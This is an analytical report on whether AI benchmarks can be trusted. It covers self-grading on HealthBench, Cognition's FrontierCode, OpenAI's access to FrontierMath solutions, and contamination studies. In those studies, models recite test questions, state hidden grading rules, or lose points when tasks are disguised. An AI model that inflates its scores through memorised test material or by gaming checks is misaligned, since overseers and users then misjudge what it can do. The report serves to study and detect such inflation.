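HealthBench divides the work between doctors, who wrote more than 48,000 grading criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which grades answers against those criteria. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agree with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That is useful evidence, but a grader can agree with doctors on most answers and still score its own too highly. GPT-4.1 was also one of the two models that OpenAI said had outperformed physicians, so it had graded its own answers. Because HealthBench is public, Pombal and colleagues could regrade it with other models.

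The claim about outperforming physicians also depends on the human baseline. With AI models from September 2024, doctors who edited a model's answer could improve it, while doctors working alone scored lowest. An author could then have reported either that AI beat doctors or that doctors improved on AI, depending on which group they used as the baseline. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians without any such help.

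The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench, alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free product for medical staff. ChatGPT for Clinicians came first on the benchmark. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives its score as 59.0, compared with 43.7 for physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1.

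ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 12 points higher than Claude, but nearly 11 of those points came from the product built around its model, GPT-5.4. Outside the product, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, which was 1.1 points above Claude. None of the rivals' scores was for a comparable medical product.

A lead that small could easily come from the grading. GPT-5.4 was itself the grader, and a bonus like the 4 points that GPT-5 gave itself on the original HealthBench would be larger than the lead. The bonus here may differ, since the 4-point figure is for an earlier model on a different version of the test. The scoring rule also deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 3,000-character answer loses nearly 3 points. A penalty is sensible because a long answer can otherwise meet more criteria just by mentioning more things, but its size could decide which of two close models comes first.

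Task selection may have worked against OpenAI. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. If the doctors were probing OpenAI's own models, this selection would have lowered those models' scores relative to rivals'. The published scores don't show whether this outweighed any advantage from the grading.

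A developer that releases a benchmark together with a product also controls the timing. It can see how its product does before deciding whether to publish, and rivals have had no chance to work on the same weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't always hold back a benchmark it fails to win, since it published GDPval when a rival was ahead. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI also uses both versions of HealthBench, its medical benchmark, to measure its own models' progress, so its later models will tend to be good at what it decided to measure.

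### FrontierCode: the author's model fell to sixth

Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin and also trains its own models. Its FrontierCode benchmark tests whether a software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would accept a model's code. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote the first version's 150 tasks and their grading criteria, and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task. Devin helped look for loopholes in the criteria. Programs check whether the code works, while AI models grade qualities such as style. Cognition keeps the tasks private so nobody can train on them.

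One task shows how much a score can depend on the criteria. The model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, but a later change to the function could separate the lines, so the solution breaks a blocking criterion and scores zero. One experienced maintainer might insist on this criterion, while another might accept the code and tidy it up later. Opus 4.8 still led the benchmark's first version, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3%.

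In September 2026, Cognition opened the announcement of its model SWE-2 with a score of 50.0% on its own benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1. This was within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The comparison table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) also includes a much less flattering result from Terminal-Bench 4, where SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

There is little sign that SWE-2 was specially fitted to FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, a Chinese model. That training added 5.8 points each on FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4, and 4.5 each on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. If the training had mainly suited FrontierCode, the gain there should have been clearly larger than on the other benchmarks.

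FrontierCode 2.0 followed in October, less than seven weeks after the SWE-2 announcement. Its tasks come from more software projects, require larger changes and have 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives these scores:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
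| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Cognition's model, SWE-2, dropped from third to sixth on the new version, which seems to have been harder for both SWE-2 and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 fell by almost the same amount, and SWE-2 stayed about 6 points ahead of it, so the benefit of Cognition's training seems to have carried over rather than being specific to the old version. Cognition may still have an advantage from applying the same idea of good code to its training and its benchmark. But it replaced a test on which its model looked close to the best with one on which the model scored about half as much as the leader.

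Outsiders cannot check these scores by running the private tasks themselves, although Cognition offers to test any developer's model. *Benchmarking is Broken* warns that a private benchmark leaves its curator in sole control of access, updates and scoring. A FrontierCode score on another organisation's site is not necessarily an independent check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, for example, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard.

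### Why developers are involved anyway

Good benchmarks are expensive. For GDPval, OpenAI collected nine comparisons per model on each of the 220 public tasks, or 1,980 comparisons. At an hour each, grading one model takes nearly 2,000 hours of professional time, not counting the time spent writing the tasks. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of FrontierCode's original 150 tasks, or at least 6,000 hours in total. Few university groups could pay for this much work.

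Developers also have engineers who know how to test AI agents. Cognition built a tool that adapts a task's checks to a model's solution, so that correct code doesn't fail just because it uses a different function name. By Cognition's count, FrontierCode passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. While auditing tasks for version 2.0, one of Cognition's agents found a security flaw in the original software, which the company reported to the maintainers.

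A company with a product also sees where current models fail in ordinary use. Cognition put more weight on unstated requirements because its experience with Devin suggested that models often miss them, so people have to step in. A researcher who tests models only on carefully written instructions could easily overlook this weakness.

A developer can contribute some of these things without controlling the content of the test. It can pay without choosing the tasks, and it can publish its checking software for others to inspect. Its knowledge of failures is harder to separate from bias. If OpenAI supplied a hundred cases that ChatGPT had got wrong, they might be excellent test questions, but selecting them that way would put OpenAI's own model at a disadvantage. Collecting failures from several developers' models would spread that disadvantage more evenly.

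## What did funding FrontierMath give OpenAI, and did it affect the scores?

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and then used it to advertise a model. The deal gave OpenAI ownership of the problems, most of the solutions and, for a while, a veto over public disclosure of its involvement. The published scores don't show that any of this helped OpenAI's models, but the comparisons are too small to rule out an advantage of ten points.

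The problems are divided into four tiers of difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A model can reason at length and run code, but only its final answer counts. A program checks the answer, which is often a single whole number. This makes scoring quick and objective, but it also makes the answers useful for cheating, since a model that has memorised the number gets the point without doing any mathematics.

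### What OpenAI received for its money

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms in January 2025. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see them and their solutions, except for a held-out set that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

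OpenAI could not veto Epoch's results, but it had an answer key that its competitors lacked. It could score any version of a model on FrontierMath itself, as often as it liked, while Anthropic or Google had to rely on Epoch to run the test. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, confirming that OpenAI had the dataset and had used it to evaluate its o3 model in-house.

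A developer can benefit from an answer key without training on it, because the key makes test-set tuning possible. The problems would be useful even without their solutions, because a company could pay mathematicians to solve them or to write similar ones for training.

That weakens Epoch's planned held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI was to receive the statements but not the solutions. A model tested on them could not have memorised Epoch's answers, but its developer would still have known the questions.

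OpenAI also promised not to train on the material. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this agreement was verbal. A written contract would have been easier to enforce, but it would have been no easier for outsiders to check whether OpenAI kept to it. As Epoch described it, the promise covered training but not the use of scores to choose between versions of a model.

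We have only OpenAI's word that FrontierMath played no part in its decisions while it was building o1 and o3. Nat McAleese, who worked there, said so publicly. This is plausible for o3, because OpenAI scored it on a version of FrontierMath dated 26 November 2024 and announced the result on 20 December. That left little time to adjust the model to the problems, although earlier batches may have reached OpenAI sooner. OpenAI also had a reason not to train on the test, since it would then lose a way to measure its progress. But the denial covers only those two models, and OpenAI has had much more time with the problems since then.

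### Who knew, and when

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. It first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support in an update to its paper on the day o3 was announced. Epoch did not yet say who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. It explained those terms in January, after contributors and researchers raised questions.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement either. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and keep the problems out of email to prevent AI companies from getting them, although some of the mathematicians were writing problems for OpenAI.

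Epoch's accounts of what it was free to say differ. Co-founder Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who the funder was and that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch later said that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but that it needed OpenAI's permission to make OpenAI's involvement public. Both can be true if Epoch was free to mention "an AI company" but not to name it. Besiroglu also said that Epoch had told some mathematicians about the funding without naming the company. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) added that only contributors who explicitly asked had learned of the relationship.

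On either account, Epoch could have told every contributor more than it did. OpenAI shares responsibility for the public silence, because Epoch asked for permission to disclose before the November launch and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The reason for the delay is not known. OpenAI may have been careless, or it may have wanted the benchmark to look independent when o3 appeared.

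Accounts of the held-out set also conflicted. Besiroglu initially said that it already existed and allowed Epoch to verify results independently. Glazer said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it, and Epoch said the same in its formal statement. So when OpenAI announced its o3 score, Epoch did not yet have a finished held-out set for checking it.

Late disclosure can't change how many problems a model solves, but it did affect how people understood the o3 result when it came out, because many believed that no developer had seen the test. It also denied contributors the chance to refuse the work or ask for stricter terms. The problems were no easier than before, and Epoch could still run them on anyone's model, so Romer goes too far in calling the affair "the collapse of Frontier Math". The affair instead made one company's scores harder to trust. Epoch conceded in June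 2025 that OpenAI's access had "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the livestream that o3 had reached this level "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing on each answer. He was comparing an unreleased model with unusually generous resources to "all offerings out there", which were products people could already buy.

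OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch tested it within days. The model scored about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

Chance can't explain a 15-point drop. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the standard errors of their scores are about 3.2 and 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, and the drop is about four times that.

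Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible explanations: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing, or used a set of problems different enough to affect the score. The problems alone probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If all 180 were still among Epoch's 290, and o3 had solved the same 45 but none of the 110 new problems, it would still have scored 15.5%.

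The other two explanations have better evidence, as does a fourth, that the model itself had changed. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* cites Glazer as saying that OpenAI's result used far longer reasoning than ordinary users could get. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) adds that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, tuned for chat and products and given less computing per answer. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs its own reasoning test, saw a similar fall. The preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with much more, while the released model scored 53% at its medium setting.

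Scores also fell on ARC Prize's test, which OpenAI did not own, and this suggests that the drop on FrontierMath had little to do with ownership. But the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not directly trained the released model on it, which may explain part of the fall on ARC Prize's test.

The gap between the two FrontierMath runs is better evidence of a difference in how much computing each used than of cheating by OpenAI. OpenAI held the solutions to most of the 290 problems Epoch used. If it had trained its models on those solutions, the released o3 should have benefited too, unless only the preview was trained that way.

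Chen announced the 25% score, but according to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's published December results also included a lower score that matched what Epoch later found.

### Did OpenAI's models do better on the problems it could see?

A more direct test is to compare a model's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its score on problems whose solutions Epoch withheld, but a small withheld set gives an imprecise answer.

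Take the original plan of 250 seen problems and 50 withheld ones, and a model that solves 25% of both. Using the formula from the first section for each set and combining the two, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) = 0.067, or 6.7 points

A gap has to be about 13 points, nearly twice the standard error, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. If access really did add ten points on the seen problems, a single comparison would show a gap that large only about a third of the time. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 withheld problems. Splitting the 300 problems evenly would reduce the standard error to 5 points, but would still miss many advantages large enough to change which model comes first.

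The final numbers were close to the plan. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, leaving 53 solutions withheld. In Tier 4, OpenAI had both the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems and neither for the other 20, which makes Tier 4's held-out set stricter but very small.

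Epoch AI has published the split for several OpenAI models. The GPT-5 Pro figures come from its *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count problems solved in at least one of two runs. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch withheld them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 |
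| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 |

On Tier 4, the models did worse on the problems OpenAI could see than on those it couldn't, the opposite of what we would expect if they had memorised the answers. Epoch fairly described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting".

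The gaps are still oddly large. If the two sets were equally hard and access made no difference, the probability of a split at least this lopsided would be about 7% for GPT-5.4 Pro and about 3% for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The results for different models are also not independent evidence, because related models tend to solve the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that any model had solved before. The most likely explanation is that the 20 withheld problems happen to be easier.

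If so, the comparison can't settle the question, because easier withheld problems could hide a benefit from access to the other 28. A better test would add a model from a competitor that had access to neither set of solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 Tier 4 problems: 7 of the 28 that OpenAI could see and 11 of the 20 withheld. If a competitor's model also solved 18, but with 3 of the 28 and 15 of the 20, OpenAI's model would have earned an unusually large share of its points on the problems OpenAI could see, even though it did worse on them than on the rest. If the competitor's model also solved 7 and 11, there would be no sign of an advantage. Epoch has tested competitors' models on the same problems, but its announcements give the split only for OpenAI's.

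In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The standard error is about 7.5 points, so the data fit anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. Epoch correctly reported that the difference was not statistically significant, but 53 problems are too few to show that there was no effect. Here too, the two sets may differ in difficulty.

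The secrecy of the 20 withheld Tier 4 statements also depended partly on how OpenAI handled its users' data, because Epoch AI sent all 48 problems to OpenAI's computers when it tested OpenAI's models. It sent them twice to test GPT-5 Pro, once by hand through the web app and once with its usual harness, and again to test GPT-5.2 Pro. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI looked at the problems, and the solutions stayed with Epoch.

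### What Epoch changed

In June 2025, Epoch committed to keeping ownership of its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing a benchmark or by letting any company pay for access. It also promised to tell all contributors who was funding the work and to name the funders when it released a benchmark. These commitments did not change the existing contract. OpenAI kept its exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, and a similar arrangement covered Tier 4, which Epoch was about to release.

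*FrontierMath: Open Problems* shows how the new policy works. It contains problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, each with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns this benchmark and that anyone can buy access to the verifiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* says Epoch will grant that access uniformly and never exclusively.

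When the benchmark launched in July 2026, OpenAI was the only company that had bought the verifiers. It again had something its competitors lacked, but this time they could have bought it too. A verifier lets OpenAI check its own attempts immediately, without going through Epoch. The purchase could not have included answers to the problems, because nobody knew them. The new terms remove OpenAI's control over who else gets access, although Epoch still earns money from a company whose models it tests.

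xAI also paid Epoch, in its case to test Grok 4, and supplied free computing power. Epoch disclosed this, signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%, noting that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. xAI can hardly have wanted that score, so it is decent evidence that the payment didn't buy a favourable one.

Epoch has also come to rely on developers for early access to models. In June 2025 it was still considering whether to test models before release, and worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from publishing what it learned. It later tested GPT-5.4 before release. OpenAI can grant or refuse this access each time, regardless of who owns the benchmark.

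### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in Tiers 1 to 4. It released the corrected version on 12 June. Epoch corrected 135 problems and deleted 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, of which two are public.

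Errors in 42% of problems seriously undermine the accuracy of the old scores, but they don't show bias. When the answer key is wrong, any model that solves the problem correctly loses credit. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar.

The rankings also give a little evidence about whether OpenAI's access affected the scores. When the answer key is wrong, a model is unlikely to match it by solving the problem, but it can match it by having memorised the key. If OpenAI's models had been gaining points this way, they would have lost those points after the corrections, while their competitors gained. The rankings stayed broadly similar, which is evidence against large-scale cheating, but they are too coarse to rule out a handful of points. A much better test would count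 how often each model had given the wrong official answer, separating the problems for which OpenAI had the solution from those for which it didn't. Epoch's notes on the revision don't include such a count.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the revised version of FrontierMath when it came out. Anthropic had no access to the solutions, so OpenAI's privileges were not enough to keep it in first place, though they may have reduced Anthropic's lead.

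### GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%

OpenAI regained the lead in September 2026. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, against 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These percentages correspond to solving 40 and 36 of the 41 private problems.

Access to solutions can't explain most of Astra's score. Epoch had originally withheld 20 of the Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, and the revision deleted seven. Even if all seven came from the withheld group, 13 of that group remained. Astra failed only one problem in the whole tier, so it must have solved at least 12 whose solutions Epoch had withheld, assuming OpenAI had not obtained them in the meantime. A model that can solve those problems could probably solve most of the others without seeing the solutions.

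Astra's lead over the Claude models is only four problems. Suppose that Astra solved everything Fable 5.1 solved and four more. Two equally good models whose results differed on four problems would split them four to nothing, in one direction or the other, 12.5% of the time. The four could also be problems that OpenAI had been able to study, since the published totals don't show which problems they were. So the score is strong evidence that Astra is very good at this kind of mathematics, but weak evidence that it is better than Fable.

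A general note under the tables in the announcement explains that OpenAI's models ran in its research environment or through its commercial service, but it doesn't identify who carried out each evaluation. OpenAI also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch on the page: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." He may well be right, but readers of a launch page can mistake praise from the benchmark's author for independent confirmation of the score.

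Tier 4 now has almost no room left to separate the best models. On 1 September 2026, Epoch introduced a successor of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The problems and the testing code are public. None of the 68 had a known solution in August 2026, so no funder could have had an answer key for the first round of tests.

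Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra alone many more attempts, often with larger budgets, after which it had solved five in total. Counting the three extra solutions would have raised its score to 7%, but Epoch excluded them from the benchmark result because the extra attempts did not follow its fixed rules. Those attempts brought the computing bill to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

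## How do test questions get into training data, and how much do they raise scores?

OpenAI needed a contract to see FrontierMath's solutions, but most benchmarks are public, and a developer that uses web pages as training data can train on their questions and answers without intending to. The effect on a score ranges from nothing to more than ten percentage points. Outsiders can often show that a model was trained on a test's questions, but measuring how many points this added is much harder.

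### How a test reaches the training data

The simplest way for test questions to get into training data is through a web crawl. Developers collect training text by copying web pages in bulk, and benchmark creators often put their questions and answers online for others to use. Most developers keep their collections secret, but a few are public. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one of these, DCLM-baseline, for benchmark questions and flagged 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. It also flagged 32.6% of the entries in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 17 times as many as it flagged using a collection from 2020.

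Test questions can get into training data even if developers exclude the official files, because people copy and discuss them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions as sources. It also includes the datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Some test material was online before the test existed. SWE-bench, for example, takes its problems from public software projects, where the faulty code and its repair had already been published.

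Test questions can be reworded before they enter training data. Developers often have a model write new training examples, called synthetic data, based on existing ones. If the existing examples include test questions, close copies of those questions enter training. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which training on rephrased or translated test questions also raised scores.

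Some developers may add test questions on purpose. Wu and colleagues cite reports that allege this, but such allegations are weak evidence about any particular model. Intent is also hard to infer from a model's behaviour, because a model can recite a question equally well whether an engineer added it or a crawler found it. Whether the developer acted deliberately matters a great deal when judging the developer, but the score is unreliable in both cases.

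A model can also find the answers during the test. A coding task usually includes the project's history, which may contain the official fix. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch deletes all history after the date of the problem and cuts off network access.

### Memorised answers and familiar material

Django, a popular tool for building websites, supplies many of SWE-bench's problems. A model that has memorised a Django repair can reproduce it. If the model has only read a lot of Django code, it still has to work out the repair, but its familiarity with the code helps it find where to make the change. That familiarity also helps customers who work with Django, but not those whose software is private.

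Both kinds of knowledge raise the score and are hard to separate. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere. The 53% suggests that a model can often name a file through general familiarity or a good guess, while the higher figure for SWE-bench points to more specific knowledge of the benchmark or its projects.

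### How to detect contamination, and what each method misses

The direct way to find out whether a model trained on a particular test question is to search its training data, but normally only the developer can do that. Even companies that let anyone download their models usually keep the data private, for commercial and legal reasons. As *LogitTrace* (2025) points out, researchers therefore usually can't verify this and have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

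Developers themselves mostly look for text overlap. A program searches for long runs of words that appear in both the training data and the test, and the developer deletes the matching documents. This catches exact copies but misses paraphrases and translations. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) therefore considers word matching insufficient on its own. Word matching can also flag documents that don't contain a test question, such as a well-known article quoted in a reading test.

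A benchmark author can make filtering easier by adding a long, unique random string, often called a canary, to every file. Developers can then discard any document that contains the canary. Outsiders can ask a model to complete it, which the model is unlikely to do correctly unless it trained on a marked file. But someone who copies a question into a blog post will probably leave out the canary, and the filter protects the test only if developers use it.

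Outsiders can also try to make a model reproduce the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tried this with four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and continued writing after answering it. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with the next questions from the same test, in their original order and with the official answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". The original order suggests that the model was trained on a copy of the test file, since scattered discussions of the questions would be unlikely to preserve their order.

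A model that reproduces a test question wasn't necessarily trained on it. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one can often write the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, including two that reproduced very little else. A model may also have been trained on questions it can't reproduce. DeepSeek's base model reproduced fewer than 0.1% of MMLU's questions, although more than a quarter of MMLU turned up in DCLM-baseline. DeepSeek may have filtered them out, or the model may have been trained on them without becoming able to reproduce them.

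A model's output during a task can suggest that it was trained on test material. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examined Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model stated a rule that was in the hidden checks but not in its instructions, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so on one. An AI judge counted these cases, and some may be good guesses. For example, one task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the checks required, but a musician might have guessed similar ranges because there are conventions for them.

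The remaining methods check whether a model scores lower on new questions. One is to write a parallel test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Another is to compare scores on questions from before and after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. Neither requires access to the training data, but with both, a lower score may be due to harder questions rather than contamination. *Uncheatable Eval* adds that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee a clean test, because new questions may repeat old ones.

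### GSM1k: a parallel test

A good parallel test takes a lot of work. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and by 2024 the best models were scoring above 95% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI wanted to find out how much of this came from memorization. The company hired people to write new problems without AI help. The writers saw three GSM8K examples at a time and had to write problems with the same number of steps. Reviewers discarded a problem if a second person got a different answer. From the remaining problems, the researchers picked 1,205 whose answers were also similar in size to GSM8K's, and called this set GSM1k.

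GSM1k was checked against GSM8K in three ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models, whose training data predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests.

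Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Chance can't explain a gap that large, because the standard error of the difference between two tests of this size is at most about 2 points. The drops were most consistent in Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

The leading models may still have seen GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company probably did not filter the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. If so, strong models' good results on easy arithmetic are weak evidence about harder tests, where a model can remember an answer it is unable to work out.

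Contamination also didn't fully explain the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text, a sign of having been trained on it, tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. One of the most affected models assigned the text fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems or used test scores to choose between versions. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in their published training data, yet those models' scores hardly dropped.

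### How many points contamination adds

If a model has memorised a share c of a test and would have solved a share p of those questions anyway, then

Points gained = 100 × c × (1 − p)

If a model has memorised a fifth of a test's questions and gets all of them right, its gain depends on how many it would have solved anyway. It gains 1 percentage point on an easy test where it would have solved 95% of them, and 12 points on a hard test where it would have solved only 40%.

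Researchers can measure how much contamination raises scores by deliberately training models on test questions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics.

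By the paper's figures, a hundred copies come to about 140 million tokens (word fragments), or 2% of the largest model's training data. An accidental leak would be a far smaller share of the trillions of tokens used to train a commercial model. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text weakened the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest in the experiment, with 344 million parameters, was far smaller than commercial models. The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to commercial models.

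Contamination seems to raise scores much more when it happens late in training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of each of six benchmarks. Its average score on those benchmarks was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another. Training on 1.2 million examples without the benchmarks gave a higher average, 61.2%, but required nearly 90 times as much data as the contaminated training.

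The estimates are less certain for models that companies have already released. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* rescored its four base models on 20 benchmarks, counting a model's answer as wrong whenever it had recited the question. Two lost less than 2 points on average, MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0, and ERNIE lost 16.6, which moved it from first place to last.

A model may be able to solve a question that it can also recite, so those losses don't show how many points each model gained from contamination. ERNIE recited 80.1% of GSM8K and scored 91.2% on it. Its score after rescoring was 17.2%, which implies that it solved about 92% of the questions it had recited and 86% of the others. If it had solved both groups at the 86% rate, its score would have fallen by about 5 points, not 74. On HumanEval it solved every problem, recited or not. This comparison may underestimate the effect of contamination,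 since ERNIE may also have trained on the questions it didn't recite, and only a test on new questions could measure that effect reliably.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to that by disguising SWE-bench Verified. Their software replaced each project's names with invented ones before the model saw the code, so Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". It restored the original names before running anything. It also reworded the problem descriptions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it. The bugs and the tests stayed the same.

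| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, which may be why its drop is the largest. For the other three models, changing the names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the descriptions lowered them by at most 2.

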